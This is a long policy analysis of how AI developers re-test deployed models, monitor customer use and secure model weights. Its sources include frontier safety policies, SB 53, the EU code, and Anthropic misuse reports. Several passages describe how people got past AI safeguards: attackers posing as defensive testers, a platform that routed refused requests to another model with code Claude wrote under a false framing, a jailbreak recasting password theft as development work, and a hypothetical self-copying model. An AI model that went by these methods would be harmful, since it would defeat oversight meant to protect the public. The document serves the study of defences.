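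The third version, in February 2026, shifted to relying mainly on Risk Reports, which describe what Anthropic's models can do, how people or the models themselves might cause a catastrophe, and how well the safeguards work. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to publishing one every three to six months. The reports cover all publicly deployed models, and those used only inside the company if they could pose significant additional risks.

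Anthropic has since amended the policy several times. Version 3.2, in April 2026, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, refined the rules for "off-cycle" updates on the risks of individual models. These updates let Anthropic report on a change in one model without waiting for the next regular report.

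Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, keeps the Risk Reports but makes the consequences of a bad result less automatic. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to give any model that crossed a threshold a specified level of protection or take it out of use. Anthropic now explains in a Risk Report whether it believes the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks. It still plans to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but it no longer commits to keeping the risk from its own models at an acceptable level regardless of what competitors do.

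Anthropic argues that a careful company could make the world less safe by pausing while others carried on with weaker safeguards. Competitors with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development, and the careful company would no longer be able to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy also specifies less in advance about which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic says it cannot give highly specific details at this stage and asks for a strong argument instead. This could produce a more thoughtful assessment than a fixed test, since old tests become less informative as models improve. But outside review becomes more important, because companies may disagree about what counts as a strong argument. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned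 the method of a Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low.

### Schedules at other companies

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine of twelve companies whose policies address how often to evaluate models, including policies with only a loose commitment. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the same twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and gave seven of them 10% or less for evaluation frequency, because those seven did not commit to a regular schedule.

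The table shows the policies with a clear interval, and Meta's, which has none. The entries for Microsoft and Naver, a South Korean internet company, describe the policies that Stelling and colleagues graded in 2025.

| Policy | What prompts a new assessment | Fixed interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1 (2023) | Time, or a fourfold increase in effective compute | Three months |
| Anthropic, version 2 (2024) | Time, a fourfold increase in effective compute, or the Responsible Scaling Officer's decision | Six months |
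| Anthropic, version 3 (2026) | Regular Risk Reports, with extra updates on individual models | Three to six months, for the reports |
| Microsoft | Time | At least every six months |
| Naver | Time, or a sixfold increase in performance | Three months |
| Meta, version 2 (2026) | A new release, a material change to a model, or new circumstances | None |

Microsoft's commitment addresses later capability gains most directly. Microsoft says its six-monthly evaluation is meant to assess progress in enhancements such as fine-tuning and tools.

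Other large developers mostly re-test models in response to changes they make themselves. OpenAI's second framework, from April 2025, applies to an existing model if the company changes how it offers the model so significantly that earlier reports are out of date, for example by allowing fine-tuning or publishing the weights. In its 2025 framework, Amazon promises to re-evaluate a deployed model before any major update that could meaningfully improve it. In the framework that Stelling and colleagues graded, Google DeepMind says it may update its safeguards if monitoring after release shows a need, but does not commit to testing them periodically.

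Meta's approach depends heavily on getting the first assessment right. The company says it tests models with the tools and scaffolds people currently use, and lets them work until their scores stop improving or they reach their length limit. If it might publish the weights, it also trains the model on dangerous subjects to see how capable it could become. This makes sense for an open-weight model, which Meta can't withdraw, but it doesn't help with techniques invented after release. Meta could re-test a hosted model against those techniques and withdraw it if necessary, but its policy doesn't require it to re-test on any particular date.

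### What the outside graders found

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk, graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

The frameworks scored poorly on explaining how later enhancements, such as fine-tuning and scaffolding, affect the companies' assessments. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, and seven companies scored 10% or less. Nine companies also scored 10% or less for having a process to identify new kinds of risk after release. Their policies mostly list dangers they already know about, so a re-test would check for those and might miss an unexpected one.

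The grades measure how clearly a company has committed itself. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the grades do not measure the quality of a commitment or whether the company keeps it, so a high score does not mean that a company tests often enough. Anthropic got 100% for evaluation frequency because it specified both a time interval and an increase in compute, but its interval was six months, while Naver's was three months and earned 90%. Anthropic and Meta have also since replaced the versions of their policies that Stelling and colleagues graded.

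Outsiders have difficulty checking whether a re-test has taken place. No company scored above 25% for letting third parties examine its evaluation methods or contribute to them. Anthropic scored highest for allowing outsiders to repeat its evaluations, with 50%, but it could choose whether to involve them. The public knows about the three-day delay in 2024 because Anthropic disclosed it. A company that promises only to evaluate its models "periodically" has no fixed deadline for doing so.

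### What the law requires

California and the European Union have given these company policies some legal force. California's law, SB 53, requires large developers of frontier models to publish and comply with a framework, which must explain how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities. Stelling and colleagues interpret the law as allowing a fine of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, but it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

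SB 53 requires a company to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, but it sets no interval for re-testing. The reporting requirement does not cover a model that has become more useful to hackers only because outsiders have written better software for it. A duty to re-test such a model has to come from the company's own framework.

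This may discourage precise promises. A company that promises a test every six months could be in violation if it finishes three days late, but it would face much less risk if it had promised only to test "as appropriate". The law could therefore make companies more likely to keep to a good schedule once they publish it, but less willing to publish one.

Companies can also separate their legal commitments from their voluntary ones. Anthropic describes Version 3.4 of its main policy as a voluntary framework and says that it deals with differing or additional legal requirements in separate documents. Zvi reports that Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, has criticised Anthropic's separate compliance framework as weaker than the main policy, with no binding provisions on models used inside the company. If Anthropic published a Risk Report late, it would break a promise in its main policy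 but not necessarily violate SB 53.

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm across society. A company can show that it complies by signing and following a code of practice published in July 2025. The code is more specific than SB 53 about what should happen after release.

Measure 1.2 of the code calls for lighter evaluations throughout a model's life. Companies choose the trigger points, which can depend on time, training compute, inference compute, user access or the tools available to the model. Measure 3.5 requires companies to gather information about a model once it is on the market, so they can judge whether its risks are still acceptable.

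Under Measure 7.6, a company must update its report on a model if it has reason to believe its earlier case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Possible reasons include further training, new tools, more inference compute, serious incidents and better evaluation methods. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before it offers the changed version. It must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

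The European code therefore covers most of the capability gains that can occur without retraining. However, it lets the company choose the trigger points for lighter evaluations, and new evidence leads to an update only if someone recognises that it matters.

### The gap for older models

Developers often keep selling an older model after they release a stronger one, because the older model may be cheaper or customers may have built products around it. People keep improving the scaffolds and tools that work with it, but some of the developer's duties to assess it become weaker.

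The European code requires six-monthly report updates only for a company's most capable models. A company can skip an update if it is due to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model's capabilities, behaviour and available tools have not changed since the last report. Once the company releases a more capable model, the older one may no longer need regular updates. The company must still update the older model's report if new evidence seriously undermines it, but it no longer has a deadline to look for that evidence.

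Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a similar weakness. It compared each model with the last one that had gone through full testing. If Anthropic had just tested a new model, an older and weaker one would not normally count as notably more capable, so it would not need its own test. The six-month rule might have required one anyway, but the wording left unclear whether the six months were counted separately for each model.

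Developers have good reason to concentrate on testing the newest model. Testers can try the latest techniques on it, and if it stays below a threshold, weaker models with the same techniques probably will too. One careful evaluation can then cover several models, which leaves more time for good elicitation.

This argument no longer works when the new model crosses the threshold. The developer gives that model stronger safeguards, but the result does not show whether the older model has also crossed the threshold. The older model may still have the weaker safeguards that were appropriate when it came out. An attacker might then prefer it, because it is only slightly less capable and answers requests that the new model refuses.

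The argument can also fail if the new model is not better at everything. Liu and Han found that a scaffold that works well with one model may work badly with another, so a test of the newest model could miss a technique that suits an older one.

Anthropic's third policy addresses the problem on paper, because its Risk Reports cover every publicly deployed model, though not necessarily in equal depth. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a chapter of nearly 60 pages, excluding its appendix, on the danger that a model might itself act against its developers' intentions. About one page of that chapter deals specifically with models other than Mythos 5 and a model the report calls Model 2.

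One page may be enough for that danger. Anthropic expects it to matter most, in the near term, for models that AI companies use extensively in their own work, which are likely to be the newest ones. For hacking and weapons, however, outsiders can choose which model to use, so a cheap screening test of each older model would give better evidence than an assumption based on the newest one. If even that costs too much, the developer of a hosted model can withdraw it from sale.

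## What does customers' use reveal about capability?

Testers can only re-test a model with techniques they know about. Customers try many others, and the developer of a hosted model can look for the results in its traffic. But developers built most of this monitoring to catch misuse, so they often learn about capability as a by-product.

### How developers monitor use

Monitoring starts with automatic classifiers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists several kinds, including language models prompted to judge a conversation, models trained for the task, and probes, which are small classifiers that use a model's internal activity as input. A classifier that runs in real time can block an answer before it reaches the user. The developer then knows that somebody asked for help with a forbidden subject, but not whether the model could have helped.

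Slower checks run after the model has answered. One of Anthropic's risk reports lists this "offline monitoring" separately from its real-time classifiers. Reviewers of a flagged conversation can consider the account behind it, which sometimes matters more than any single answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio in China that used Claude to play more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps in two weeks. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play and showed neither the deception nor the charges for messages.

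The most detailed evidence comes from investigating accounts. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, investigators get leads from detection tools, the staff who enforce the company's rules, intelligence partners and public sources. They then work out what the user was doing and how. By combining many conversations, they can sometimes see the tools used with the model and whether an attack worked.

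Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk actors now stand out by how they orchestrate their attacks rather than by their technical skill. This is a reason to pay attention to scaffolding, although the study covers only people Anthropic caught.

Developers can learn about ordinary use by summarising many conversations without letting staff read them. Anthropic's tool Clio has a language model describe conversations, groups similar descriptions, and shows staff only the groups large enough to protect individuals' privacy. Anthropic has used privacy-preserving analysis to study about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people.

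Clio's designers, whom Rao and colleagues cite, describe a trade-off between privacy and granularity. This complicates capability monitoring because a new dangerous ability will probably appear first among a few unusual users, and the summaries leave out groups that small.

Finally, companies can exchange findings, which helps when someone uses several models at once. The dating studio used Claude for the conversations and other companies' models to suggest replies for its human workers and to edit pictures. Anthropic shared the details with those companies. But Rao and colleagues list several obstacles to sharing. Logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, the company may have promised business customers not to share, and no central body collects reports of serious flaws.

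### What the 2025 espionage campaign revealed

Anthropic's investigation of GTG-1002, a Chinese espionage campaign it detected in September 2025, shows how much a developer can learn about a model inside an attacker's scaffold. The attackers connected Claude Code to ordinary security tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to other software. These connections let Claude, for example, run commands on remote machines and control a web browser. The scaffold kept track of each attack and combined results from different sessions, so Claude could resume work days later without a person explaining what had happened.

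Anthropic published rough timings for two parts of the operation. In one, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing and testing an exploit, and using it to get in. The human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours logging in to a database, extracting its contents and sorting them by intelligence value, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes on review. People made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign, according to Anthropic.

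Claude carried out long sequences of steps against real organisations, using a framework that no evaluator had designed. A test of separate hacking skills would not provide this evidence. However, the case is hard to turn into a measurement, because we don't know how well defended the targets were or how the attackers would have done without Claude.

Even basic figures can be wrong at first. Anthropic's public summary originally gave the peak as thousands of requests per second. A day later, the company corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second, which is still too fast for human hackers.

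Anthropic also got this evidence late. The attackers' claim to be doing defensive testing worked long enough for them to launch the campaign, and Anthropic's systems detected them only because the activity continued. Anthropic then took ten days to map the operation, banning accounts as it found them. It has since improved its cyber classifiers and begun developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

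By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. Publicly available frameworks such as PentAGI now provide much of the scaffolding. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, also had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rewrite it until it went undetected. Anthropic says that capable attackers could now, at least in theory, get past new detections faster than defenders can produce them.

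### The misuse report of September 2026

Anthropic's September report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It deals with seven kinds of harm, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and other developers covertly copying Claude's abilities. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they do not show how common misuse is.

Five of the cases involve biology. All are examples of dual-use research, which can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes.

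| Research | What Claude did | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Later helped to edit research documents | Blocked the requests for help with a grant application |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Helped with study design, data analysis and writing over several weeks | Blocked the work on stronger models, which left the researcher with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 |
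| How orthopoxviruses, a group that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Drafted a whole grant application | Did not block it |
| An atlas of venom molecules, and software to optimise them | Helped to develop both | Mostly let the work through |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped with several projects and co-wrote progress reports | Mostly let the work through |

The orthopoxvirus case reveals the most about what a recent model can do. Claude Opus 5 wrote the application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design, doses and statistical plan. Anthropic does not report how good the application was, and even a good one would leave the laboratory work to do.

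Anthropic estimates that Claude gave limited help in the bird flu case, much of it clerical, and notes that this fits what it already knew about Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. The estimate therefore partly relies on earlier knowledge of the models, which makes it weaker evidence of their capability than an independent check would be. The case also shows that safeguards distort the evidence. If classifiers reliably keep dangerous subjects away from the strongest models, the logs will mostly show what weaker models can do with those subjects. Only one of the misuse cases, a case of covert copying, involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos-class models.

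In Anthropic's view, the cases show that researchers linked to certain states are evading its access controls to get help with dual-use work. The company does not claim that the scientists intended harm or treat the cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate and imposed the bans as a precaution.

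Some of the coverage confused capability with use. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that the cases provide "evidence of capability", but Anthropic's report uses that phrase to describe evaluations. Anthropic argued that evaluations can show what a model is able to do, but not whether anyone would use that ability to develop a weapon. It published the cases because they bear on whether anyone would.

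According to the report, Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. The figure is not a count of weapons programmes, and it can't be used to estimate how much dangerous research customers in general do.

Anthropic's biological classifier let through most of the work in the venom and toxin projects because it was designed to stop novices from recreating known weapons, and these projects involved new compounds. Classifiers built to detect known dangers are unlikely to flag an ability that nobody expected. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts for using Claude from regions where the company does not offer it.

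Occasionally, an investigation shows what happened outside the conversation. A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write guidance software for weapons. The group then test-fired a guided rocket and returned to Claude within hours to find out why the test had failed. Even in this case, it is hard to know whether the software, the hardware or the people caused the failure.

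Anthropic has also developed controlled evaluations of conventional weapons development and of finding people from fragments of information, and says that models are consistently improving on them. This seems the right way to combine the two kinds of evidence, because investigators can notice what people are trying to do with a model, and evaluators can then measure how well the model does it.

### Measuring autonomy from ordinary use

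Usage data can also show trends among customers who are doing nothing wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long it works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed during the study, but the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

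The increase was smooth across Anthropic's releases of new models. Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Trust may explain part of the increase. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. If this is right, what people get out of a model can keep growing for months after its release, even without new techniques.

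However, turn length is a poor measure of capability, because a better model might finish the same job sooner and a more ambitious user might assign a longer job. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was growing quickly, but this is unlikely to mean that Claude had become less capable.

Anthropic's data on its own staff's use of Claude Code come closer to measuring ability. Between August and December 2025, the tool's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude judged which tasks were hard and whether they succeeded, and Anthropic released new models during those months.

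The results are also difficult to compare with formal tests. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, whereas the longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. The gap between these figures does not measure unused ability, because METR's figure is the time a human would need for the task and Anthropic's is the time the model ran.

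Anthropic can see less when customers build their own agents. It sampled nearly a million tool calls, in which a model uses a piece of software, and had Claude score each for risk from 1 to 10. Attempts to install hidden code that would steal access keys formed one of the riskiest groups, with an average score of 6.0. Anthropic believes that many apparent thefts of data were security tests, but it cannot reliably tell a test from real use.

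### Missing and misleading traffic

Some customers have zero data retention contracts, under which the developer keeps no record of their conversations. The chikungunya researchers reached Claude through a platform that used a zero data retention service to hide its content. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners that offered zero data retention.

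When Claude would refuse a request, the platform also sent it to a competitor's model instead. Before releasing a change, the platform's developers could run a test that failed if a forbidden request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developers presented it as a way to deal with excessive refusals. Because of this routing, Anthropic's servers never received some of the requests from which it would have learned most about the research.

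Resellers also make customers' use harder to interpret. The account used for the orthopoxvirus application belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. An investigator who assumed the account had only one user would misjudge both the customers' aims and how much the model had contributed to any one project.

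People can also divide a project into pieces that look harmless, as the weapons developers in Anthropic's report did by spreading their work over many sessions. Anthropic cannot reliably link separate requests from a customer's own software into a single session, so a long and impressive piece of work may look like many small ones. Businesses that build products on a model may know more, but Rao and colleagues cite research showing that AI developers depend on them to monitor use and share what they find.

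Cloud companies could help fill this gap. Goemans and colleagues suggest that these companies look for unusual patterns in computing use, and inspect selected logs if a classifier also flags a concern. They doubt that misuse will always need enough computing power to stand out, and the low cost of the UK AI Security Institute's long hacking runs supports them. Monitoring also faces large legal and commercial obstacles, especially when customers run confidential work on rented machines.

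Retaining more data would make investigations easier, and Anthropic argues that some retention is necessary for safe access to advanced biological capabilities. It also wants to reserve the most sensitive capabilities for verified users. Verification would help establish who is asking and why, but it would do less to show how good the answers were. Customers have legitimate reasons to want confidentiality, and participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops repeatedly asked how to monitor systems without invading privacy.

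### Signals from outside the servers

Developers can learn about new techniques without reading anybody's conversations. Goemans and colleagues propose that developers follow leaderboards for agent benchmarks, such as SWE-bench for programming and Cybench for hacking, along with the code-sharing site GitHub, the preprint server arXiv, X and Reddit. When someone finds a new way to improve a model, the developer would re-assess the models it has already released.

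A published technique often comes with details that usage logs lack. Fang and colleagues reported how many flaws they tested, how many attempts GPT-4 needed and how other models performed in the same set-up, so OpenAI could have repeated the experiment. A company that found a similar program in its traffic would first have to work out what the program was for, and might never learn how often it failed.

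Public results can miss capabilities, because attackers have little reason to publish their best methods and a leaderboard covers only the skills its designers chose to test. A new high score may also reflect chance or a loophole, as when models in Liu and Han's early runs downloaded the published fixes. Developers should therefore treat a high score as a reason to run their own test rather than as a finding about capability.

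Another obstacle is the number of new agents, most of which add nothing important. A developer could narrow the search by starting with tools its investigators have already seen attackers use. PentAGI is one candidate. An evaluator can download it, connect it to each model still on sale, and measure the result under controlled conditions.

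## Why does monitoring depend on the weights staying secure?

Suppose a developer connects PentAGI to a model it has sold for a year, and finds that the combination can break into networks that the model could not break into before its release. The developer can block some requests, limit how long the model works on a task, or stop selling it, but these measures only affect the servers that run the model for customers. If somebody copied the weights six months ago, they can run the copy on other servers, and PentAGI works just as well with it.

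The general argument has four premises:

1. People can get more out of a model after its release than its developer found beforehand.
2. Monitoring reduces the resulting risk only if the developer can learn of a gain and then act on it.
3. The developer sees how people use the model, and restricts that use, through the servers that host it.
4. A stolen copy runs on servers that the developer does not control, and the developer cannot recall it.

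If these claims are right, a developer that discovers a gain in capability after a theft can improve the safeguards on its own service, but it can't add any to the stolen copy.

AI companies give similar reasons for protecting their weights. Magic, which builds models for programming, writes in its safety policy that the effectiveness of its safeguards is "generally contingent on the models being securely in our possession", according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These safeguards include monitoring a model's outputs for misuse and training it to refuse harmful requests. Unlike monitoring, refusal training carries over to a stolen copy of the weights, but a thief can remove its effects by fine-tuning. Amazon likewise warns that someone with unauthorised access to its weights could remove or bypass its guardrails.

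Eleven of the twelve company policies in that collection address the security of model weights. Naver's does not, although it schedules frequent evaluations. Naver may still protect its weights well, but frequent tests are less useful without a commitment to keep the model where the company can act on the results.

### What a theft takes away

The first premise has good evidence behind it, although the size of the gains varies a great deal between tasks. The third is easiest to check by going through the measures available to a developer. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, sort them into five groups:

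- blocking particular users or groups of users
- limiting how often people can use the model
- restricting what it can do, for example by filtering its answers or reducing how much text it can take in at once
- prohibiting certain uses
- shutting the model down, by taking it off the market or even destroying it

The developer or its partners apply nearly all of these restrictions on the servers that run the model. A ban on certain uses is partly an exception, since the developer can state it without enforcing it through the servers, but a thief is unlikely to obey it. O'Brien and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, limit their proposals to models whose developer still controls access. They consider the restrictions largely unenforceable for open-source models, and note that theft removes the developer's control in the same way.

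In one hypothetical case, a company raises the number of requests that customers can send each hour. Agents built on the model, which used to stop working a few minutes into every hour, become useful. Some months later, journalists discover that people are using such agents in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company's security team reads the story and restores the old limit for everyone except a few approved customers, such as emergency services.

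If someone had stolen this model, the company would still have read about the campaign in the newspaper, but the new limit would have stopped only its customers' agents, not the thief's. The old limit wouldn't have applied to the thief either, so the thief could have had working agents before any customer did. Restrictions on a hosted model can therefore delay customers' access to a gain in capability that a thief with enough computing power gets immediately.

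The table separates four functions of monitoring. "After a theft" refers to what each can do about the stolen copy.

| Function | Before a theft | After a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Re-testing the developer's own copy | Shows what the model can do with current techniques | Still works, and gives a minimum estimate for the stolen copy |
| Following public research | Brings in new techniques to test | Still works, but misses methods the thief keeps private |
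| Observing use | Shows what customers attempt, and sometimes whether they succeed | Shows nothing about the stolen copy |
| Restricting or withdrawing access | Can reach every user of the hosted model | Has no effect on the stolen copy |

The first two functions still work after a theft because they don't depend on where the thief runs the model. The developer still has the original weights and can try every published scaffold on them. So only part of monitoring depends on secure weights, but that part includes the developer's most direct means of reducing the risk.

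The monitoring functions that survive a theft still have some value. If a re-test shows that a new scaffold makes the model good at finding flaws in a certain kind of software, the developer can use its own copy to find those flaws first and report them to the people who can fix them. It can also warn governments about what the thief may now be able to do. These steps are slower than changing a server setting, and they depend on other people acting. They also work better against some dangers than others, because a software company can issue a patch within days, while nothing comparable exists for most biological threats.

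After a theft, the developer can still monitor and restrict the users of its hosted model. If the thief keeps the stolen copy secret, most of those users will never obtain it, and the developer may lose oversight of only one organisation. But if the thief publishes the copy, anyone with enough hardware can run it beyond the developer's reach, including people banned from the hosted service.

The developer may also not know that the weights have been stolen. The stolen copy sends no data back, so the developer's dashboards would look the same as before. Fewer attempts to misuse the hosted model might mean that the safeguards were working, or that the most determined attackers were using the stolen copy instead.

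### Fine-tuning out of sight

A re-test gives only a minimum estimate of what a stolen model can do, because a thief with the weights can train the model to stop refusing, then train it further on examples of hacking or laboratory work. The developer never receives those examples, whereas a customer would have to upload them to do the same training through the developer's fine-tuning service.

The developer's copy and the stolen one become less alike over time. Testers can reduce the difference by fine-tuning their own copy as they expect a thief would, which Anthropic's earlier policy required. They can remove the refusals and train the model on public material about dangerous subjects, but they lack secrets that a foreign intelligence service might have, such as unpublished software flaws or results from a weapons programme. An organisation that would not send such secrets to an American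 company's servers could use them freely with a stolen model, so theft can allow some gains from restricted data that access to the hosted model would not.

Stealing the weights also gives an attacker more time to work on getting past the model's safeguards. Someone attacking a hosted model has to get past them on every request, and each attempt may expose the attacker. With a private copy, the thief can fail a thousand times without anybody noticing, so they can try techniques that rarely work.

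### How much does a theft matter?

Secure weights do not prevent misuse through the hosted service. The espionage group that Anthropic detected in 2025 did not need to steal Claude, because it could open accounts and lie about what it was doing. O'Brien and colleagues point out that patient attackers can spread their actions over such a long period that nobody connects them. A developer that discovers a danger may also hesitate to act, because withdrawing a model can break customers' products, cost the company money and drive people to less careful competitors.

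All this is true, but it means only that secure weights are not enough on their own. When Anthropic found the espionage group, it banned the accounts and improved its classifiers, which later attackers then had to deal with. It could have done neither if the group had been running a stolen copy. The objection does affect how much monitoring is lost in a theft, though. A developer that hardly looks at its traffic and never restricts a model loses little when someone steals the weights.

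The thieves who matter most are organisations able to steal well-protected weights, and they can probably also afford the chips to run them, since using a model costs far less than training one. Most individuals could not run a stolen leading model, because such models seldom run on home computers and someone has to set up the hardware, get the model running efficiently and keep it working. But a thief without suitable hardware could still sell the weights or publish them.

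A thief's hardware limits how widely they can use a stolen model. A criminal group with a few rented machines might run a handful of long attacks at once, while the developer's data centres could run thousands. This limit matters for abilities that depend on inference compute, such as searching many programs for flaws. A single running copy may be enough for other abilities, such as helping one person plan laboratory work.

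A stolen model also becomes outdated. It receives no updates unless the thief trains it, and within a year it may be much weaker than the models anyone can pay to use. If a comparable open-weight model is available by then, the stolen one adds little to what a malicious user could already do.

However, a model does not become less capable when newer models overtake it. If it can help a beginner make a known pathogen, it can still do so after a better model comes out, and its scaffolds will have improved by then. Obsolescence reduces the risk more in hacking, where defenders can use newer models to find and fix flaws before an attacker with the old model exploits them. Even then, the fixes only help if users install them, and many users had not installed fixes for the flaws that GPT-4 exploited in 2024.

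### Theft before release

Someone can steal a model's weights before its release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, criticises companies and evaluators for concentrating on tests carried out just before release. That approach suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. A powerful model can endanger the public while still inside the company, because a thief might take it, an employee might misuse it, or the model might act against its developer's intentions. METR compares this with research on dangerous pathogens, where governments require strong security long before there is a product to sell.

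METR also distinguishes between decisions a company can reverse and those it can't. A company can end the risk from outside customers by taking a model off its public interface, and the risks from internal use by ending that use. But stopping training does not remove the risk of theft, because the company still has the weights. Even storing them is dangerous without strong security.

This objection corrects the argument's starting point and strengthens its conclusion. The developer needs secure weights from the moment a model could become dangerous, which may be partway through training. A thief who takes an unreleased model gets it before the developer has any record of how customers use it. The model may also not have had refusal training yet, in which case the thief doesn't need to remove it.

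Weight security also matters after a model is retired. Withdrawing the model from sale prevents customers from misusing it, but the developer still has to guard the weights until it deletes them. The security team may give an unprofitable old model less attention than a new one, even though techniques for using the old model keep improving.

Some companies decide how strongly to protect a model based on how dangerous it currently appears. Magic promises to introduce the main measures in its policy if it sees evidence that its models are proficient at the dangerous tasks it has identified. Microsoft strengthens its protection of a model according to how dangerous the model appears before safeguards are applied. These rules are risky if a model's abilities can grow, because somebody could steal the model while it seems harmless and has only basic protection, then wait for a technique that makes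 it dangerous. A company that relies on such a rule therefore needs to forecast what a model might plausibly become able to do, as well as test what it can do now, and protect it accordingly.

METR recommends that companies test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, try to forecast the abilities of future models, and secure their weights before developing more powerful models. It still supports testing before release, which helps reduce misuse by customers.

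A model's weights could also get out without a person stealing them. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a model copies itself to other machines without permission, somewhat like a computer worm. The developer would probably have no control over those copies either.

### Stolen access

Someone who steals a password to a hosted model can use the model but doesn't have its weights. News reports sometimes describe both this and the theft of weights as a "stolen" model, but the consequences for the developer are very different.

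In April 2026 a small group gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic was then offering only to selected organisations. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg, a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors got in using their existing access to Anthropic's services. The group had learned how Anthropic named earlier models from a data breach at Mercor, a recruitment company that works with AI developers, and used this to guess where Mythos was located online. The worker then let colleagues use the model.

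The group reportedly avoided questions about hacking and asked for simple things, such as websites, so that Anthropic would not notice and shut it out. The threat of being cut off restrained the group before Anthropic had identified anyone. People with a copy of the weights would have had no reason to be so careful.

This restraint is not very reassuring, because it also meant that Anthropic's logs contained no sign that the wrong people were using the model. A group with a more definite aim could have accepted the risk of discovery and worked quickly. The espionage group of 2025 could get into a target within hours. Closing an account after an attack ends the group's access, but it doesn't undo the attack or take back what the model has already written.

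Criminals also steal access on a larger scale. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* describes LLMjacking, in which attackers use someone else's AI model through a stolen access key or an unprotected server. The victim pays for the computing, while the attackers stay anonymous and avoid bans on their own accounts.

The developer's options depend on whether the attackers hijack a hosted model or an open-weight one. If they use a stolen key to a hosted model, their requests still reach the developer's servers, under the victim's name. The developer can cancel the key, although this interrupts an innocent customer and the attackers may have other keys. If they take over a company's server that runs an open-weight model, the model's developer doesn't see their requests. The company could look at the requests and shut down the server.

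Researchers at the security firm Symantec showed how much a server's owner can learn from the requests it receives. In the summer of 2026 they set up a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. It received more than 127,000 requests, mostly from people looking for usable models or trying stolen keys. The operators of one attack tool believed the decoy was a real model and sent it their entire set of instructions. The instructions described about 74 tools and told the model to look for targets, steal databases and install cryptocurrency-mining software, working for up to 100,000 steps without asking for approval. They also contained a jailbreak that presented reading other people's passwords as ordinary development work.

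An evaluator could rebuild much of the attackers' scaffold from the instructions the decoy recorded. The decoy did not act on them, so it gave no evidence of how well the tool works. Symantec got the instructions only because the attackers were using a server they did not own. Attackers with stolen weights and their own machines would not have had to send their instructions to anyone.

### Weights held by partners

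Developers often let cloud companies run their models, which puts the weights on machines the developer doesn't own. Unlike theft, this happens with the developer's agreement and under a contract. But the developer now needs the cloud company's help to observe or restrict how the model is used, which it wouldn't need if it ran the model itself.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers keep a record of everyone who can use a model and how, where the model runs, and whether any other party has full access to it. They distinguish partners who run their own copy from those who send requests to the developer. Those who send requests lose access as soon as the developer stops answering. To withdraw a model from partners who run their own copy, the developer has to get each of them to switch it off, and needs an agreement that lets it demand this at short notice.

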